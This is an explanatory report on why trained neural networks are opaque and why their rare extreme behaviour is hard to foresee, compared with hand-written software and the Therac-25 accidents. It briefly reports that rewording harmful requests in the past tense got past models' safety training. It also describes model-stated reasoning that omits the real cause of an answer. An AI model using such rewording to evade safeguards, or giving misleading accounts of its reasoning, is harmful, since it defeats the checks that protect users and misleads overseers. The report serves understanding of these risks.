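# Opacity in machine learning and the risk of extreme behaviour that developers cannot anticipate

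## What does it mean for a system to be opaque, or for its behaviour to be out of range?

A machine learning system is opaque when people who can see every part of it still cannot explain why it behaves as it does. Opacity arises because developers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples, rather than writing the program's rules themselves as in ordinary programming. The finished program, called a learned model, runs on those numbers. Developers can describe the procedure and the examples in detail, but they often cannot say why the model gave one answer rather than another. This may matter little in everyday cases, where they can check how the model has performed so far. They have no such record for cases that are very rare or unlike anything anyone has tried, which is why extreme behaviour is a concern in those cases.

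### Neural networks, training and sampling

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of small units called neurons, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that reads handwritten digits, an example from *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), pixel values enter at the input layer, the middle layers extract features of the image, and the final layer outputs a digit. Nobody codes those features by hand. In image networks, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers.

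Training sets the weights. Leaving out the fixed function, a neuron with two inputs and weights of 0.5 and 0.2 turns inputs of 1 and 2 into 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. If the right answer is 1.5, the output is 0.6 too low. One of the oldest training rules changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times that weight's input. With a fraction of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, to 0.56, and the second by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, to 0.32. The same inputs now give 0.56 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 = 1.2, so the error has halved. In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation calculates how a change in each weight would change the final error. The training program uses the result to adjust all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times on a very large number of examples.

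Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words. This report calls all of these numbers "weights", though some are biases, which a neuron adds to its sum instead of multiplying by them. No person chose any of the final values. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

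A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system samples, meaning that it picks a token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the network then computes probabilities for the next one. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "of" 0.02, so "all the" should follow the opening in about 34% of runs (0.44 × 0.77) and "all of" in about 0.9%.

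Two people can type the same question into the same model and get different answers, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network. Users usually can't see all of that context, because a chatbot's operator places a block of instructions, called the system prompt, before their words. A developer can remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, so that the same input gives, in principle, the same output. Randomness is not the source of the opacity, however, because removing it doesn't explain why "all" scored 0.44.

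In the first stage of training a language model, the "right answer" is the token that came next in some real text. Later stages use other signals, such as rewards for outputs that people prefer and penalties for those they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers typically alternate this later training with tests until the results show that the model meets their requirements. They therefore stop when the model does well on the cases they have looked at.

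### Secrecy, lack of skill, and what remains

People complain of "black boxes" for different reasons. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret. A system may be open to inspection but unreadable to most people because reading code is a specialist skill, a problem Burrell called technical illiteracy. The third kind comes from the way learned models work at scale, and it remains even for experts with full access, because the mathematics that training produces does not match the way people reason.

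The remedies differ too, since disclosure remedies secrecy, while education or a hired expert makes up for lack of skill. *Public Constitutional AI* reports that the legal scholar Simon Chesterman similarly distinguishes between opacity that governments and judges can deal with by calling on experts and "natural opacity", which is inherent in some deep learning methods and poses new problems for the law. Secrecy is a serious problem in its own right. Companies usually limit what they tell outsiders about training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that policymakers would still lack that information even if every scientific gap were closed. But publishing every weight and training document would not help a developer's own engineers explain the model. The subject here is only the opacity that remains for experts with full access.

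A system can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, describes opacity as a barrier between engineers and their own creation that persists although the details of the software "are knowable down to the last bit". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes neural networks as structurally transparent, but with inner workings that elude understanding. One reason is the length of the computations. The philosophers Beisbart and Räz, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), argue that humans cannot follow the computations within a reasonable time, either in training or in use.

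Checking every multiplication would probably not be enough to make a network understandable, however. It would show that the answer followed from the weights, but would not explain it in recognisable terms, such as "it saw a loop at the top, so it read a 9". Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to philosophy in his work on computer simulations, called this further difficulty representational opacity. The patterns inside a network may not correspond to any familiar concept, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes that, if they don't, nobody can tell how the model accounts for what it is modelling.

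*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the finished model's outputs, from learning opacity, which concerns how the network came to learn what it did. Designers with complete access to the training process may still not understand it. One puzzle is "benign overfitting", in which a network fits even the noise in its training examples but still does well on new ones. Learning opacity makes it harder for developers who cannot explain a model's outputs to use its training to predict whether it will behave in extreme ways.

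Whether any of this opacity is permanent is disputed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A model is opaque in practice when it has too many connections for anyone to examine before the next version replaces it. A system is opaque in principle when it has set part of its own program and nobody need know which parts came from people and which from data. This seems a better argument that nobody knows in advance than that nobody could ever find out. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) goes further and claims that some opacity cannot be removed, even for an expert under ideal conditions. But its case rests largely on privacy, since no one can know what a body of data will reveal about a person before someone analyses it and combines it with other data. This limits what people can foresee about an analysis, but does not show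 that a finished network cannot be explained. OpenAI provided modest evidence against the claim that some opacity is permanent by training small models in which researchers could isolate the complete circuit for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark.

Researchers currently often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. This is enough to justify the doubt about extreme behaviour, without relying on the strong claim.

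### Four things that "extreme behaviour" can mean

The phrase "extreme behaviour" runs together an unusual input, a rare output, an output outside intended limits, and an output with severe consequences. Each can occur without the others:

- A machine that sorts post meets a 7 in purple crayon on silver foil, quite unlike anything in its training data, and correctly reads it as a 7.
- The textbook's language model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all of", which should happen in about nine runs in a thousand, and the sentence is perfectly acceptable.
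- A shop's chatbot, under instructions never to mention competitors, tells customers every day that the shop next door opens on Sundays, and no harm comes of it.
- A medical advice program recommends rest and fluids for a common set of symptoms, as its makers intended and as it does hundreds of times a day, and one patient turns out to have meningitis and dies.

Unfamiliar conditions and rare behaviour can also occur together. For example, a learned heating controller might do something it almost never does, and dangerously overheat a building's occupants, in weather that was not in its training data.

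Inputs, outputs and consequences can each be extreme, but in different senses. An input is extreme if it is unusual relative to the data that developers used for training and testing; the technical term is an out-of-distribution input. An output is extreme if it is rare relative to the model's other outputs, either because sampling seldom produces it or because the circumstances that lead to it seldom arise. The severity of the consequences depends on where the output is used, so a wrong number that is trivial in a quiz can be fatal on a prescription.

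An output is out of range if it falls outside what the developers intended or expected, but they may never have said exactly what that was. A specification, in the strict sense, states precisely what a system must and must not do. Several AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, but a document in ordinary language leaves many cases open. Training does not settle those cases either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the formula that training optimises is often an incomplete statement of what developers want. A language model may learn to predict the next word, for instance, when its developers really want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information.

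Whether an input is unusual and whether an output is rare, outside the intended limits or severe are separate questions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another. Researchers have found that they could get past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. The past tense is common, so a check for unusual inputs would have been of little use, yet the answers were clearly outside the intended limits. Safeguards can also fail when a prompt is in a language that was uncommon in the training data, and in that case an unusual input does lead to an out-of-range output. Risk managers have long plotted likelihood and severity on separate axes for much the same reason. Tail behaviour, meaning what a system does in its rarest or most extreme cases, is most worrying when an output is severe, outside the limits and rare enough to be missed in testing.

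### From opacity to doubt about the tail

The developers do not know the rule that the model follows, and they have observed its behaviour only on a sample of cases. Their confidence about unobserved cases must therefore come from somewhere else.

In one sense, developers know exactly what rule a model follows, because the weights are the rule, and they can run the model on any given input to see what comes out. But they have no description of the rule that would let them predict what happens on inputs they have not run, and they cannot run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a round figure for illustration, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts just 20 tokens long. Modern models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

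The sample is also narrower than the number of test questions suggests. Héder observes that the designers of a self-driving car must decide in advance how it will behave, but can foresee only some of the situations that could arise. Even a familiar situation may not repeat exactly. Héder expects that a car might classify the same street scene better on a cool day than on a warm one, because a hot processor slows down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, warns that new tools or instructions can also change what a deployed system can do, and that evidence from one configuration may not settle important questions about another.

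Good behaviour on a sample does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, because different rules can agree on every observed case and differ on others. Suppose someone sees a machine turn 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 3 into 6. The machine may be doubling its input n, or it may be computing 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which gives the same three results because the extra term is zero each time. At 4 the two rules give 8 and 14, and at 10 they give 20 and 524. Anyone who could read the machine's rule would know which outputs to expect, but no one could work them out from the three observations alone.

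Something similar happens with real models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, language models that researchers trained further to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. The parallel with the two formulas is loose, because models with similar scores can still give different answers, but someone who saw only the benchmark results would have had little reason to prefer one model to the other.

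The argument does not show that the model will do anything bad, or that confidence in it is always misplaced. Learning theory gives some grounds for confidence. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds limit, with high probability, how far a model's error rate on new cases can exceed its error rate on the training sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* credits these bounds with helping to explain why networks often do better on new cases after training on more data, but concedes that they are loose. The bounds also assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training sample, and they apply only to the overall error rate, which can be excellent even if a model's one error in a million cases is extremely harmful.

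Confidence about the tail therefore has to rest on more than good results so far. It might come from tests designed to find rare failures, statistical forecasts of those failures, a mathematical proof, inspection of the model's internals, or external limits that hold whatever the model does. The following sections assess these possible sources, beginning with why the rule is so hard to read.

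## Why can't developers explain what a trained model does?

The developers of a neural network know a great deal about it. They chose its architecture: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the connections between them. They chose the training objective, which is the measure of error or reward that training improves. They collected the training data, although nobody could read it all. Reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about 95,000 years at five tokens a second without a break. They also have every weight, and for any input they try, they can record each neuron's activation, which is the number it passes on.

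Developers lack a description of the procedure that a trained model's weights carry out. Such a description would name what the network works out between input and output, and explain how it combines these intermediate results. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide, points out that anyone with access to the computer can see the neurons, the connections and which neurons activate as the model answers, so it seems people should be able to work backwards to the procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that attempts this. Its most complete explanations so far are of very small networks.

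### Why training leaves no explanation behind

Training changes a weight only because the change reduces the error. The training program stores the new value and goes on to the next example. It does not record a purpose for the weight because it never assigned one.

After training, it is hard to work out what any one weight does because the computation is spread across many weights. In a typical layer, every neuron receives a number from every neuron in the previous layer, so almost every weight has some influence on almost every output.

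A file of weights also has no labels to mark a neuron as the one for, say, "loop at the top". A neuron's position in its layer reveals nothing about what it does either, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, and the network will still compute exactly the same outputs.

None of this rules out an explanation. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on interpretability, compares the situation to early steam engines, which people knew worked long before thermodynamics explained how.

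### A small network that researchers did explain

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the clearest examples of a full explanation of a trained network. The researchers trained a small network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. This is called modular addition, and it works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

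The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind most language models. By the end of training, it answered nearly all of the unseen questions correctly. It must therefore have learned something more general than a list of answers, but its accuracy did not show what.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. Imagine a round dial with 113 marks, on which each number is a turn of that many marks. To add two numbers, one makes the first turn and then the second. There is no need to subtract 113, because a full circle brings the pointer back to where it started. The network's procedure has four steps:

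1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113, which is k marks on the dial, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the total angle, w(a + b), using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of circles.
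4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one can barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 is only 3.2 degrees from the right answer 37, and scores 0.998 compared with 1 for 37. The network used frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, which is only roughly true, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

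Nobody designed this method, and most programmers would have added the numbers and subtracted 113 where necessary. Nobody could have deduced the network's method from the task alone, either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can learn modular addition without these trigonometric identities.

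The researchers checked their description of the network in several ways. They looked for repeating patterns in the weights that take in the two numbers, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree. The later parts of the network used five of these. As the description predicts, a sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation.

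The most persuasive evidence came from ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. With the five frequencies deleted from the output scores, the network did no better than guessing. Deleting everything except those frequencies reduced its error by 70%, so the parts the description left out were slightly harmful overall. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the error by only 3%, and the network got just as many answers right.

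The study also shows how little developers can learn from the usual training records. Early on, the network memorised the training questions and got them all right. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, its error stayed flat on both the training questions and the unseen ones, so someone watching only the scores would have missed the rotation method taking shape inside the network. Results on the unseen questions improved suddenly only later, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

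This network has about 227,000 weights, based on its published dimensions, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 1.8 million times as many. The task was also unusually favourable because it consisted of one exact operation, a well-known branch of mathematics described the solution, and the researchers could check every possible question. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task. Larger models contain more circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a function together), and those circuits are larger. There may be no comparably short description of how a language model drafts a legal letter.

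### Neurons with several meanings

A natural first step in studying a larger network is to find out what each neuron responds to. If one neuron responded only to dog snouts and another only to the colour red, researchers could label them and then study how the labelled parts connect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons do respond to only one thing, but that they seem to be rare in large language models.

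Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image networks that respond to odd pairs such as poetry and dice. In a well-known example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of the two is in the picture. They would have to look at other neurons, which may also be polysemantic.

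The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that concepts share neurons, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950.

Elhage and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of directions. If each neuron's activation is a coordinate, the activations of two neurons give a point on a flat sheet, and those of 10,000 neurons give a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a famous person, and each feature can have its own direction in this space. Later layers detect a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that direction. Features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere with each other, but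 a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles.

Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the number of features that fit into n neurons as roughly exp(Cn), where C depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Suppose a network can tolerate an overlap of 10%, meaning that one feature at full strength looks like any other feature at no more than 10% strength. Any two directions must then be between about 84 and 96 degrees apart. A standard calculation with randomly chosen directions shows that C is at least 0.0025 for this overlap. For 10,000 neurons, C = 0.0025 gives exp(25), or about 72 billion features.

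Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to use this extra room. They trained networks on artificial data whose features were all known, to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When most features were present most of the time, the networks represented the most important ones in one dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them, with some interference between them. When a network stored five features in two dimensions, and each feature was present in 5% of examples, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon.

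A simplified version of the pentagon shows how this works and how it can fail. The directions are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the neighbouring directions, 2 and 5, and −0.81 along 3 and 4. The network can subtract 0.31 from every measurement and set anything negative to zero, which leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each measures 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the same steps. Feature 2, which is absent, measures 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and stays positive. The network therefore detects feature 2 and misses the two features that are present.

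If the features occur independently, features 1 and 3 appear together in only one example in 400, so storing the extra features lowers the training loss more than avoiding this mistake would. Mistakes like this could cause some tail behaviour in a real model, because they would appear only when an unusual combination of features came up. But this is a conjecture from a toy example, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks.

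If superposition is common, individual neurons are the wrong parts to label. Many researchers have therefore tried to recover the hidden directions instead, often with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks designed to separate the mixed activations.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make polysemantic neurons famous when he co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. In his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, he argued that researchers had misread these neurons. He blamed the apparent muddle on ordinary problems such as bad tools and bad descriptions rather than superposition.

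*I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, quotes his account at length. He had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common and realised it was a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases make the "V shape" reading attractive because, unlike "cats and cars", it gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table.

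Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last seem unrelated when compared on their own. Another neuron seemed to respond to words with "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. If he is right, networks put things together because they are related, whereas under superposition they put unrelated things together because these rarely occur at the same time.

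He also reported a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counted neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. He estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. The other 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that these figures depend on the thresholds used.

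Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023. *I Can See Everything* warns that the two are not like for like, and the details bear this out:

| Model | What the researchers counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | About 307,000 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
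| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

The two figures for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, are the fairest comparison. Sampling error is small, since a random sample of 500 should put the true share within about four percentage points of 70%. But the test changed as well as the tools. An explanation can correctly describe a neuron's main function and still account for less than half of the variation in its activation. Some neurons could therefore have failed the 2023 test and passed the 2026 one without anyone understanding them better.

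Researchers have no agreed test for whether a neuron has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five that they use: the neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description in ordinary language, plays one causal role in the computation, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the inputs that make the V-shape neuron fire look coherent once someone has named the shape, but the neuron may still play different roles when the network recognises a cat and when it recognises a car.

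Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts whether anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and labelling each neuron doesn't explain what the pairs do.

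Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a more modest claim, because it makes the old description incomplete rather than false. Cammarata has also said that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and promised the details in a technical companion paper. IBTimes UK described that paper as still to come, and Head Topics noted after the revision that the findings had not been peer reviewed. Outsiders need the paper to check how he chose the neurons and judged the labels.

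If the audit holds up, it would solve much of the problem of unlabelled parts, but it would not yet provide the kind of explanation that exists for modular addition. If 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons each had one main meaning, about 92,000 others would not, and labelling the 70% would still give only a list of parts. Knowing that 44 neurons in the modular-addition network responded to frequency 14 would not have been enough to show that the network was adding angles. The researchers also had to trace how those neurons affected the output scores, and then test their account by ablation.

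### Why developers cannot simply ask the model

Developers cannot rely on the explanations that language models readily give for their answers. A model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, and training has pushed its output towards what people write or what they prefer to read. Developers cannot, in general, train a model to describe its own computation accurately, because they have no accurate description to compare its answers with.

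Suppose a language model had learned to do modular addition by rotation, and someone asked how it got 37 from 100 and 50. It would probably reply that it had added the numbers to get 150 and then subtracted 113. People explain such sums this way, so the training text would contain similar explanations, and someone rating the reply would probably approve of it. The reply would describe a correct method, but not the one the model had used.

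A model's text can also mislead readers about the order of the model's computation. Emmanuel Ameisen works on interpretability at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, he reports that researchers who look inside a language model often find it working out what will come several tokens later. A reader could not tell this from the text alone.

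Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. These steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses them as context when it computes the answer, so they can affect it. But the answer may already be determined before the model writes the steps, or may depend on something in the prompt that the steps leave out. Researchers call reasoning "performative" when it is more of a display than a cause of the answer, and in March 2026 Goodfire published a study by Boppana and colleagues on how to detect it.

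Developers can check particular cases by altering the input, much as Nanda and colleagues altered the network. They might add a remark to a multiple-choice question that a professor favours option B. If the model usually picks B with the remark and C without it, the remark caused the change, and any stated reasoning that doesn't mention it leaves out the cause. If the reasoning does mention the remark, this shows only that the model disclosed the one influence the developers thought to test. In rare or unfamiliar cases, they may not know which influences to test.

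## How does the problem differ for hand-written software?

When a hand-written program does something strange, a programmer can read its source code, the text people wrote, which other software turns into instructions for the computer. The people who wrote it usually had a reason for each part and often recorded that reason. Engineers can therefore check source code in ways that would make no sense for a file of weights. But these checks do not prevent every disaster, and some hand-written programs have grown so large that nobody understands them as a whole.

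### What programmers can do with source code

Imagine a program that controls the heating in a care home. Its specification requires the heating to switch off when any room reaches 26°C. One line of the program compares a temperature with 26, and a comment beside it gives the requirement's number and mentions that heat is dangerous for older residents.

In hand-written software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as switching the heating off at 26°C, to the line of code that implements it, and can also trace the line back to the requirement. Engineers call this traceability. If no code matches a requirement, someone probably forgot to implement it. Code that matches no requirement may do something that nobody asked for. A neural network could also learn to switch the heating off at 26°C, but its developers could not usually identify the weights responsible, or name a requirement that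 explains any one weight.

Programmers also divide large programs into modules, which people can write and review separately. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, discusses information hiding, in which each module keeps the details of one design decision away from the others. The paper pairs this with a module guide, which helps designers and maintainers find the parts of the program that concern them. In the heating program, one module might contain all the code that depends on the make of thermometer. If the home buys new thermometers, a programmer rewrites that module, and the others can stay as they are if they still receive temperatures in degrees Celsius.

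Suppose that one bedroom reaches 31°C while the heating stays on. Engineers can rerun the program on the recorded temperatures and pause at each line to see what it does. They find that it checks the average temperature of all the rooms, 22°C, against the 26°C cutoff, when it should check the highest. The two rules give the same result when every room is about equally warm, so months of good performance might not have exposed the mistake, but someone reading the code carefully could have found it on the first day.

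The engineers can fix the fault by replacing the average with the maximum. They can then search the source code for everything else that uses this comparison. If only the heating switch uses it, they have good reason to expect that the change will not affect the lighting or the fire alarm.

### Why retraining is harder to confine

Developers usually correct a network's behaviour by training it further on examples of what they want, which changes weights that many other answers depend on. The training step described at the start of this report moved a single neuron's weights from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.56 and 0.32, which brought its output for inputs of 1 and 2 closer to the right answer, 1.5. Suppose the neuron also had to handle inputs of 2 and 1, and that its original output for them, 1.2, was already right. The same training step raises that output to 1.44, so improving one answer makes the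 other wrong.

Training on both cases would solve this. Weights of 0.3 and 0.6 give 1.5 for the first pair of inputs and 1.2 for the second, as required. But the output for inputs of 3 and 0, which neither example covers, has fallen from 1.5 to 0.9. Nobody chose that change, and someone who looked only at the two training examples would not notice it.

A large network has so many weights that training can often correct one kind of answer while leaving most others nearly the same. But developers have no equivalent of searching the source code to find out which other answers change. For example, training models to sound warm also made their medical advice less safe.

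Machine learning developers repeat their tests after retraining a model, just as programmers run regression tests after changing code. In both cases, the tests detect only changes in the behaviour they cover. But programmers can also use the program's structure to work out how far a change could reach and decide where to test most thoroughly.

### What structural coverage measures

Aviation software developers use the structure of the code to check the tests themselves. DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, requires developers to write tests from the requirements and then, for the more critical software, to measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests ran. If a line never ran, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the line may serve no purpose. The developers have to find out which, and then fill the gap, remove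 the line, or show that it cannot run by accident.

The standard gets stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. If a failure would be major, the tests must run every statement in the code. If it would be hazardous, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. If it could be catastrophic, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage).

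For example, a program might deploy an aircraft's spoilers, the panels on the wings that help it slow down, if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic mode is on. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic mode on | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
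| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so that condition must have changed the outcome. For the same reason, the lever must have changed the outcome between tests 1 and 3, and the automatic mode must have changed it between tests 3 and 4.

A program can have full test coverage and still be wrong. Tests in which every room had the same temperature would run the faulty line in the heating program without revealing that it used the average temperature. But a gap in coverage shows developers a particular piece of behaviour that nobody has tested.

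Testing a neural network leaves almost none of its code unexecuted. The code that runs a large language model can be a few hundred lines long, and it mostly does the arithmetic of individual neurons. Each neuron computes a total from its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, often one that just replaces negative numbers with zero. The computer repeats these lines an enormous number of times for a single input, and some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive. One run therefore executes nearly every line and covers both the negative and positive cases.

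Everything a network has learned is in its weights, which are numbers that the code reads. Tests can therefore run every line of the code and leave any amount of the network's behaviour untested. Code coverage would be just as high before training, when the weights are random, or for a network that someone had trained to give dangerous advice.

Testing a neural network until every neuron has been both active and inactive is a weak substitute for running every line of a program, since two suitably chosen inputs could in principle be enough. What the network does depends on which neurons are active together. The small network that learned modular addition had 512 neurons in its middle layer. If each is either on or off, there are 2^512, or about 10^154, possible patterns. Many of these could never occur, but nobody has a short list of the ones that can.

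### The Therac-25 overdoses

Hand-written programs can also behave well for years and then fail in an extreme way. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records. One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that prevented unsafe treatment. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software instead.

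In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for an electron beam. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. Because she finished editing within the eight seconds, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the equipment into position for electrons. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

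The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over the previous two years. AECL's engineers spent a day testing it and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later the same fault gave a second patient an overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator until they found that the overdose depended on how fast she typed, so new operators would have been less likely to trigger it.

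A different mistake caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable. If the variable was zero, the program skipped a check on the position of the equipment. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

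The repair was simple. AECL changed the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 to it. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted evidence that corrections had not harmed other functions, and an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous faults. The FDA also insisted on a hardware safeguard.

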